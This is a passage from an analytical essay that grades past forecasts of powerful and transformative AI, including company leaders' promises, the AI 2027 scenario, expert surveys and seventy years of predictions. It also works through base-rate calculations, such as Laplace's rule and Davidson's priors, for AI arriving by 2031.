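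It is harder to say whether Amodei's expected date keeps receding, because he and Anthropic gave different dates within a few days of each other. Anthropic gave the White House a date of late 2026 or early 2027, with no probability. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said two, three or maybe four years, with 70% or 80% confidence, which means between March 2027 and March 2029.

Amodei's later statements are also hedged. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away but also "considerably further out". Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that it would arrive within two years. In the interview with Patel soon afterwards, Amodei gave about even odds that it would arrive in one to three years and a 90% chance that it would within ten. In June he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the patterns by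 which models improve with more computing power, held for another year or two.

The midpoint of Anthropic's original forecast for powerful AI was about January 2027, and the midpoint of the June 2026 statement is about December 2027, so the expected date moved 11 months later in 15 months. If it kept moving at that rate, the remaining 18 months would take 18 / (1 − 11/15), or about 67 months, and powerful AI would arrive in early 2032. But the midpoint of Amodei's forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations was March 2028, and measured from there, his date has moved three months earlier. Each comparison uses only two statements, which are too few to establish a trend, and quoting only the bolder earlier forecast can make a steady forecast look like a receding one.

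Another of his forecasts has until early 2031 to come true. Fortune reports that in January 2026 he claimed half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within one to five years. UNIAN's *Доведеться жити на виплати* cites a March study in which Anthropic's own economists found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, though firms had slowed their hiring of young people.

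### Agents, GPT-5 and the research intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The word "might" makes his prediction hard to refute. General-purpose agents struggled to find users in 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), while Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year by September. Agents did join the programming workforce, but McKinsey's figure for the share of firms where AI had any effect on earnings was unchanged at 37%, which suggests that few other companies saw a large difference by mid-2026.

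In April 2025, Altman promised GPT-5 in a few months, and OpenAI released it in August. The release date was the only part of his forecast that anyone could check. People were disappointed with the model because they had expected it to do more. Altman had told an audience in Berlin that he didn't think he would be smarter than GPT-5, but he offered no way to test that.

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced two internal goals for OpenAI: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. He said the company might completely fail to meet them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) declared the first goal met. It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

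OpenAI hadn't published a test when it set the goal, so the company itself chose the standard, took the measurements and announced the result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so OpenAI's claim isn't absurd, but it is weak evidence that the company will meet its 2028 goal, which requires AI to work without human help.

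### Driverless cars and radiologists

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said there would be over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 "for sure". Tesla started carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat to intervene.

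Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, in part of Phoenix. By late 2025 it had about 2,500 cars in several American cities. It would have been wrong to conclude from Tesla's failures that driverless taxis were impossible, or from Waymo's first rides that taxi drivers would soon be out of work.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025, US residency programmes offered a record number of radiology positions, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about timing but not direction.

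Software can now spot many conditions on a scan about as well as a specialist, as Hinton expected. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, examine unusual cases and take legal responsibility. In both fields, AI learned the most visible part of the job fairly quickly, while rare cases, safety requirements and the rest of the work caused the long delay. Hinton had no product to sell, so commercial motive can't explain his mistake.

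These precedents suggest that capable AI could take over whole occupations much later than its early successes imply. They are weaker evidence about AI research, where a mistake wastes computing time and no regulator has to approve each experiment.

### Forecasts that expected too little

The best evidence that forecasts of AI progress have been too cautious comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In 2025, the institute compared their forecasts with results on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and with AI's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a 9.7% probability, and AI specialists had given them 24.6%.

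The forecasts were furthest off on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, with a median date of 2035, and the specialists gave it 8.6%, with a median date of 2030. The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so the forecasters' errors are closer to one large mistake than to four. The results also concern tests, not paid work.

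Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast, which put transformative AI around 2050, was wrong in the same direction. A comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective that found she had predicted spending and chip prices well but had assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain and 200% to a 243-fold gain.

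More recent forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with what happened. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
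| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

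In one survey, even respondents who expected AI to change the world soon underestimated its sales by almost half. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure for revenue instead of the correct one, about $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still below actual revenue.

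This result is evidence against the simple view that enthusiasts always promise too much and the market then disappoints them. But people who expected very capable machines before 2030 forecast the year's progress about as accurately as those who expected them later, so a good record of predicting benchmarks a year ahead doesn't show whose long-range date is right.

The table also includes reports from late 2024 that AI progress had hit a wall. They were roughly right about making models larger, which was bringing smaller gains than before, but wrong about AI as a whole. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that no company trained a model in 2025 with substantially more computing than OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5, released that February. Companies instead developed reasoning models, and scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% before the first strong reasoning results to 40.7% a year later.

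*AI in 2026*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, predicted that 2026 would bring delays to data centres and to expected AGI dates. It expected more people outside Silicon Valley to believe that AGI would not arrive before the 2030s. It also predicted that AI adoption would keep rising quickly, which it did. But expected dates moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. This contradicts Sequoia's forecast about opinion, though AGI itself may still not arrive before the 2030s.

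Sceptics have done better with narrow claims. Marcus said that no system would solve more than four of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor judged that AI could perhaps do one. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research is already some evidence against that claim.

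### How far behind schedule *AI 2027* is

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is unusually easy to grade because it makes many quantitative predictions. It describes AI automating programming around the start of 2027 and becoming far more capable than people by the end of that year. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimated that progress on those quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as the scenario described.

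AI 2027's predictions for 2025 had mixed results. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found faulty tests in many of its hardest problems, which may explain some of the shortfall. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted, while its revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

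In a second grading in mid-2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in its scenario, with 75% as its working figure. Part of the improvement over the first grading came from dropping some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had missed badly. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The scenario also had China combining its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, which hasn't happened as far as outsiders can tell.

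The prediction in *AI 2027* that was furthest behind was how much AI would speed up AI research, which scored 17%. In a reply published by Second Thoughts, a member of the project explains that this score mostly reflects a lower estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Both gradings came before METR's November report. *AI 2027* predicted that research software would progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If AI caused 80% of the doubling that METR found at Anthropic, progress there was about 1.8 times as fast because of AI. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the scenario may be less far behind on this point than its score suggests.

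If progress runs at p times the scenario's pace, something due D months after publication takes D/p months. Coding automation was due after about 21 months and the end of the scenario after about 33.

| Pace | Coding automated | AI far beyond people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As written | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 65%, with slower growth in computing and staff | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

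All of these dates fall before the end of 2031, but the calculation assumes that the rest of the scenario will happen in the same order, only more slowly. The predictions graded so far cover revenue, computing and programming, not the later steps, in which AI systems that do research improve themselves until they far surpass people.

*AI 2027* also depicted faster progress than the group behind it expected. Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, the group's rough median for an AI that could outdo the best programmers was 2028, while the scenario had it in March 2027. A 2028 arrival would imply progress at around 60% of the scenario's speed, so a pace of 65–75% is slightly faster than the group expected.

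The authors graded themselves, but they published their calculations and admitted an error in one of their original graphs. Kokotajlo had also made earlier predictions, describing in 2021 what AI would look like each year until 2026. One of his co-authors wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo got most of it right, and that his misses included expecting American limits on chip exports to China and AI's success at the board game Diplomacy years later than they happened.

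### Late is different from wrong

A claim is late if what it described happens after the predicted date, and failed if it can no longer happen as described or if events went the other way. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code came true late at Anthropic. The superforecasters' prediction of when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad failed, because AI did so ten years earlier than they predicted. Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis is overdue, and nobody can yet say whether it will prove late or failed.

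A company that promises something in two years and takes two or three times as long delivers it in four to six years. The table applies the same multiples to two existing promises and a new one.

| Promise | Original date | Twice as long | Three times as long | Overrun that would miss 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's powerful AI, March 2025 | January 2027 | November 2028 | September 2030 | 3.7 times |
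| OpenAI's AI researcher, October 2025 | March 2028 | August 2030 | January 2033 | 2.6 times |
| A new two-year promise, November 2026 | November 2028 | November 2030 | November 2032 | 2.5 times |

A missed deadline does not prove that AGI is decades away, because someone who was badly wrong about one date can still be right that AGI will arrive by 2031.

The argument's weakest assumption is that promises take two or three times as long as predicted. The events forecast in *AI 2027* are taking about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as planned. Amodei's 90% prediction took more than three times as long even at his own company, and Musk's promised self-driving trip across America took about eight times as long and still had a person supervising. These figures also exclude promises that haven't come true, which may have the longest delays. Claims about test scores and release dates have mostly come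 true on time. Claims about machines working unsupervised, which are closer to claims about transformative AI, have been the latest.

Amodei told Patel that trillions in revenue might follow powerful AI by a year or two, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. If Anthropic's powerful AI arrived in September 2030, a two-year lag would put its economic effects after 2031.

### How much to discount each speaker

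Predicting an early date can help a company in politics, as well as attract investors and staff. Anthropic used its forecast to support policies it wanted, including tighter chip export controls and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose futures they predict.

But the motive to sell AI explains less of the companies' forecasts than it seems to. The AI Futures Project sells no AI, and its dates are close to Anthropic's. Amodei has also underestimated Anthropic's revenue growth. In early 2026 he guessed that growth, which had been tenfold a year, would slow somewhat that year. Instead, the revenue run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months.

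What people risk on a forecast can show how confident they are in it. Amodei told Patel that he wouldn't buy a trillion dollars of computing a year for 2027, because being wrong about growth by a year would bankrupt the company. He attributed his caution to uncertainty about how fast customers would adopt AI, and said he was much surer of the technology. His purchases are consistent with that explanation, but also with private doubts about the technology.

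Critics also have motives. Piper (2025), in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, found that people who disliked AI tended to assume it was useless, and that predictions based on that assumption did badly in 2025. Sequoia invests in startups that build products on top of AI, so it would benefit if AGI arrived slowly and adoption were fast.

The discounts below are judgements from a handful of cases each.

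| Speaker | Record | How to treat a new date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | Promised AI smarter than people for 2025, then for 2025 or 2026 "for sure"; years late on cars | Ignore it |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Right about conversation, late on code, probably late on powerful AI | Use the most hedged version, allow two to three times as long, and check whose work it covers |
| Altman and OpenAI | Punctual with GPT-5, vague about agents, graded its own intern | Trust release dates, but wait for outside tests of anything else |
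| AI Futures Project | Scenario running at 65–75% of its pace | Stretch the scenario by a third to a half, but not the newer forecasts, which already allow for this |
| Marcus | Right about named tasks within a year | Trust narrow claims, and give little weight to general ones about limits |
| Superforecasters | Far too slow on AI tests in 2022 | Expect AI to pass tests earlier than they say |

Amodei's dates deserve more weight than Musk's, but even a forecast that comes true can mislead. Patel conceded that Amodei's 2023 forecast about AI's conversational ability had come true, but said he had expected a system that good to automate large parts of office work. He had inferred too much from the forecast. A forecast that AI will match Nobel Prize winners by a certain date likewise doesn't establish how much work it would then do, which needs a separate estimate.

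## What seventy years of AI predictions say about new ones

According to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), some experts said in November 2026 that superintelligent AI, which would far surpass people, might arrive as soon as 2027. People have made similar forecasts for about as long as the field has existed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018, and identifies 19 surveys on the question, the earliest from 1972. Everyone who predicted that human-level AI would exist by now was wrong. Sceptics add the AI companies' missed promises to this record and conclude that the new forecasts will fail too. Whether that follows depends on how many researchers believed the old forecasts, and on what a run of failures can show about the next attempt.

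### What the founders predicted

AI got its name and its first generation of researchers around the time of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Herbert Simon attended, and in a 1957 talk he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as beautiful. He published the talk with Allen Newell in 1958. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the talk.

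In his most quoted line, Simon predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite it from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting a machine with general human intelligence.

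Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted more boldly in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to improve their own design would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years, so his predicted date had slipped by 16 years in eight years.

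The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable in other ways. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot was fit to explore the moon, though the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

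### Lighthill and the expert systems

James Lighthill's 1973 report led the British government to stop supporting AI research at all but two universities, and the American defence agency DARPA cut its AI funding at about the same time. Historians disagree about how severe this first "AI winter" was. Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field, counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

That boom came from expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One such program configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and then many of its companies failed because they couldn't deliver what they had promised.

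This episode is a reason to doubt that AI companies' accounts can show whether AGI is near. Sales grew at least several hundredfold in eight years and some customers did save money, but the technology was nowhere near general intelligence. The crash was just as poor a guide as the growth. In the middle of the boom, researchers made an important advance in neural networks, from which today's models descend, and the failure of companies selling expert systems gave no indication of how far that advance would go.

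### How many researchers believed it

Muehlhauser found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier embarrassment. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about useful narrow programs. The forecasts he examined include only three from 1971 to 1992 that gave a date for human-level AI. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where they warned colleagues against promising too much.

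Even at the peak of optimism, many informed people disagreed with Simon and Minsky. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that computers were bad at pattern recognition, judgement and insight, and might need a different design to do better. When Minsky bet in the same discussion that an existing computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique that Muehlhauser considers largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

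A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field gives the best idea of ordinary opinion. Of those who answered, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The largest group was right, and only about a quarter shared anything like Simon's optimism.

Muehlhauser also asked whether the early forecasts would have fooled him. He thinks they might have if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours and mostly talked to optimists, but that 40 hours of serious work would probably have led him to Shannon's view. He admits he can't be sure, and anyone imagining this now has the benefit of hindsight. But if he is even partly right, a careful person could have found the weakness in the forecasts by examining the arguments, without waiting decades for the predictions to fail.

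### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They used 257 AI predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the date with a 50% probability of human-level AI if they gave probabilities.

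Of the 62 predictions that the study labelled expert, 21 (34%) put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) it labelled non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI, and that recent forecasts probably shared the faults of the failed ones. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

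Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one of the options. As a result, some forecasters, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field.

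| Forecasters | Put AI 10–25 years ahead | Put AI more than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still sees a preference for predicting AGI in 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", though he calls the data "incredibly sparse". The groups differ a good deal, in the way one would expect if people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. Most AI researchers in the collection did not say "about twenty years".

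The resemblance between failed and recent forecasts is weak evidence too, because failed forecasts are a biased sample that overrepresents short ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from the research project that Grace leads, explains why with a hypothetical example much like this one. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI, one in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year predictions have failed, along with two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions, because some of the longer ones haven't had time to fail.

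AI Impacts also cleaned the collection, removing duplicates, survey results entered as if one person had made them, and some entries that weren't about general AI. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the 65 predictions that remained. Those made before and after 2000 put AI similarly far ahead. The six made before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so the field's founders seem to have been unusually optimistic, at least in public. People who volunteer a prediction also tend to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys.

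Even a forecast that stays 20 years away isn't necessarily foolish. Someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will expect a 50% chance of it arriving within the next 20 years, for as long as they keep that figure. They can't reasonably keep it forever, though, because each year without AI is a small reason to lower it.

The whole collection is a poor sample of what researchers thought. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The organisation that paid for the search had links to the futurists. A different search might have found quite different dates.

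### Dates that moved closer

Surveys that ask many researchers the same question are better evidence of how opinion has changed. AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The survey sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the latest survey.

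| Answers collected | Researchers | Date with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The figure in the last column fell by 27 years over eight years, so researchers were not just repeating the old joke that AI is always the same number of years away. Their forecasts may still be wrong for other reasons.

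The drop reflects badly on the forecasts in a different way. Consistent estimates shouldn't drift predictably in one direction, yet these dates moved earlier every time. But one large move after an unexpected breakthrough can be reasonable, and the largest came in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, but its answers predate nearly two years of progress. It invited 19,874 researchers, and about 10% replied. Portfolio notes that staff of the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. As in the 2023 survey, the date for automating every occupation, 2098, was much later than the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply. Such machines could presumably do every job, so many respondents can't have thought both answers through. Sarma and colleagues add that different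 wordings of the same definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

Researchers have done better at predicting nearer goals. Levermore (2023) checked the milestones in the 2016 survey and found that respondents had predicted fairly well which areas would advance fastest. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in game playing and robotics.

Forecasts of AGI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make and revise forecasts, have moved both earlier and later. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for AGI there had fallen from 50 years to five by 2025, even under definitions that require skill with robots. The median forecast for AGI was 2031 in 2025, while a July 2026 copy of the site's question list gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. If both figures answer the same question, the forecast date moved later by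 about as much time as had passed. The July figure predates METR's November report on Anthropic.

None of these medians is independent of the others, because the same new models and the same news reach everyone who answers.

### Seventy years without success

We can also ignore what people predicted and count how long the field has gone without succeeding. Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 18th century, gives a probability for something that has never happened. It treats every possible success rate as equally likely at the outset. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then 1/(n + 2), so the chance that it fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The trial after that fails with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Multiplying these cancels almost everything, and the chance of at least one success in the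 next k trials is

k / (n + 1 + k)

Counting each year since the Dartmouth workshop as a trial gives n = 70. For the five years to the end of 2031, the rule gives a probability of 5/76, or about 7%.

The answer depends heavily on when the count begins. Counting from 1943, when two scientists published the first mathematical model of a neuron, gives 5.6%. Someone who thinks serious attempts began in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, would count 14 failures and get 25%.

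The rule also gives absurdly high probabilities early on. It assigns success a probability of 1/2 before the first trial, so in 1956 it would have put the chance of human-level AI at 50% within a year and 83% within five years. Even Simon predicted it only within twenty years.

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, set out to repair this in *Semi-informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He kept the form of the rule but replaced the 1/2 with a more sensible first-trial probability, p. The formula becomes

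k / (1/p − 1 + n + k)

and setting p to 1/2 gives Laplace's version back. To choose p, Davidson looked at cases such as research fields that had set themselves an ambitious goal, and famous mathematical conjectures that somebody eventually settled. He took 1/300 a year as his central value and thought anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. The table shows what the formula then implies for 2027–2031.

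| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 6.6% | 25% |
| 1/100 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| 1/300 | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If p is low, the start date hardly matters, because someone who already thought AI was very hard to build learns little from another 56 years in which nobody built it.

The choice of what counts as a trial matters more. A year in the 1970s, with a few hundred researchers and slow computers, was a much smaller attempt than 2026 was. So Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total research effort, or in the computing power available for developing an AI system, as one trial. A doubling then counts as about 70 trials.

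These numbers are only illustrative. Suppose each 1% increase in total research effort counts as a trial, and the first trial has a 1/1000 chance of success. If total effort has doubled ten times since 1956 and will double once more by the end of 2031, there have been about 697 failures and 70 trials are still to come, so the probability of success by then is 3.9%. If we count increases in computing power instead, and it has doubled 70 times and will double ten more times, there have been about 4,876 failures and 697 trials are still to come, so the probability is 10.6%. Fast growth raises the estimate because the next five years will contain more trials than the average five years did in the past. Counted this way, AI companies' losses slightly raise the chance of early success, since they pay for the trials.

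Davidson's overall central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. If the chance is spread evenly over the 16 years to 2036, it is about 2.6% for any five-year period, or between 0.3% and 6% across his range. He meant the estimate as a starting point. It leaves out nearly everything we know about what AI systems can do, and he published it more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

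### Which past cases to count

Every base rate requires choosing which past cases to count, a choice that is not explicit in Laplace's rule. A new forecast of AGI by 2031 belongs to many classes of past cases, and their success rates are very different. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference-class problem.

Sceptics usually choose past predictions of human-level AI as their reference class. In Armstrong and Sotala's collection, all 15 predictions whose dates had passed were wrong. But no such prediction could come true before human-level AI was built, so the failure rate was certain to be 100% up to now, whether AGI comes in 2030 or in 2300. Such forecasts are also hard to grade. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to judge and rarely came with probabilities.

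Someone impressed by the spending on AI might compare it with technologies that attracted similar money and talent. The atomic bomb, the moon landing and the sequencing of the human genome all came within about 15 years of the start of a large, well-funded programme. Fusion power has had generous funding for decades and still supplies no commercial electricity, and Japan's ten-year plan of 1981 to build intelligent computers fell far short. Three of these five succeeded, but a list put together from memory can't measure how often such programmes succeed, and governments prefer to fund what already looks feasible.

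Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and insight explains much of the difference between these projects. People predict tolerably well when a goal needs only grind, meaning a great deal of known work, but nobody can schedule a new insight. By 1942 physicists understood fission, so the bomb was mostly grind. People who argue about whether models need a new way of learning on the job are disputing whether the remaining work on AGI is grind.

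Among types of forecast, those that extend a measured trend give the most support to early dates. Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, held for decades. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and concluded that models generally do better than expert judgement.

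But a trend can continue without producing the result the forecaster expected. All three forecasts in Muehlhauser's collection from 1971 to 1992 extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched some estimate of the human brain's. Computers reached that level more or less on time, but for years nobody knew how to turn the computing power into intelligence. METR's time horizon is a better trend to extrapolate because it measures what AI can do instead of how much computing power it has, though the tasks it uses are still not whole jobs.

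I would not expect anyone to settle on one class and defend it to the decimal point, and there is no need to.

The cases above support a starting probability of roughly 1% to 10% that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2031. They support a higher one only for someone who thinks serious attempts to build it began recently.

### Failure before success

On 8 December 1903 Samuel Langley's government-funded aeroplane fell into the Potomac River. Newspapers had good reason to think powered flight was as impossible as perpetual motion, but the Wright brothers flew nine days later. Any technology that is hard to build fails many times before it works, so we can't tell from the failures whether success is near.

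Seventy years of failure refute the optimism of AI's founders, but they should barely lower the estimate of someone who never shared it. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success within five years fell from 83% in 1956 to 6.6% now. With Davidson's central value, it fell only from 1.6% to 1.3%.

Failed predictions also show how often experts raise false alarms. If leading researchers had predicted imminent human-level AI in every decade, another such prediction would be no evidence that it was close. On Muehlhauser's account, they mostly did so between 1956 and 1973, about 17 of the 60 years to 2016, or 28% of the time. If they would be 90% likely to do so when AI really was close, a new wave of such forecasts would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.9/0.28, and so would roughly triple the odds that AI is close. That figure is crude, and company leaders have motives that Shannon didn't,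 but it suggests that their forecasts are still substantial evidence.

Evidence about the systems themselves can move a low starting probability much further. The next table starts with Laplace's rule and adds invented probabilities that AI in 2026 would be about as capable as it is, depending on when transformative AI arrives.

| Arrival | Starting probability | Chance of AI this capable by 2026 | Probability afterwards |
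| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2031 | 6.6% | 80% | 27% |
| 2032–2040 | 9.9% | 60% | 30% |
| After 2040, or never | 83.5% | 10% | 43% |

The estimate for 2031 quadruples, even with the seventy failures counted in full. Most of the increase comes from the last row, because a world in which transformative AI is very distant would usually have weaker AI than this by now. The same evidence does little to distinguish 2031 from 2035. Someone who thinks today's AI is a dead end would replace the 10% with a much higher figure, and their estimate would barely change. The record of past predictions can't settle that disagreement about the technology.

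A sceptic can fairly answer that the founders had specific evidence too. By 1960 programs could prove theorems and play passable draughts, and Simon took this to mean that machines could already think, learn and create. Later researchers called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent one. This history is a good reason to keep the numbers in the third column low.

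But the evidence in 2026 is different in kind. Computers now routinely recognize patterns and translate, two tasks Shannon singled out as hard for them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes an automated system that produced research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. It also reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. No one could compare Simon's programs with researchers in this way, because what the programs did was never close enough to a researcher's work.

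The early critics who look best today named something that machines couldn't do and explained why it mattered. Their successors say that models can't yet learn on the job or handle long, messy work. If models acquired those abilities, seventy years of failed predictions would be a poor reason to keep doubting new ones, but their absence in 2030 would be enough to show that the new predictions were too early.

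## What share prices, interest rates and a funding collapse would show

Some economists would rather infer expectations about AI from market prices than from what experts say, because investors lose money when they are wrong, unlike most of the people who have predicted AI over the past seventy years. A market collapse could itself delay transformative AI, since AI companies fund much of their research with investors' money.

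### Why expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) look at the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation. Their argument has four steps:

1. An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poor than when they are rich, so they try to spread their spending over time.
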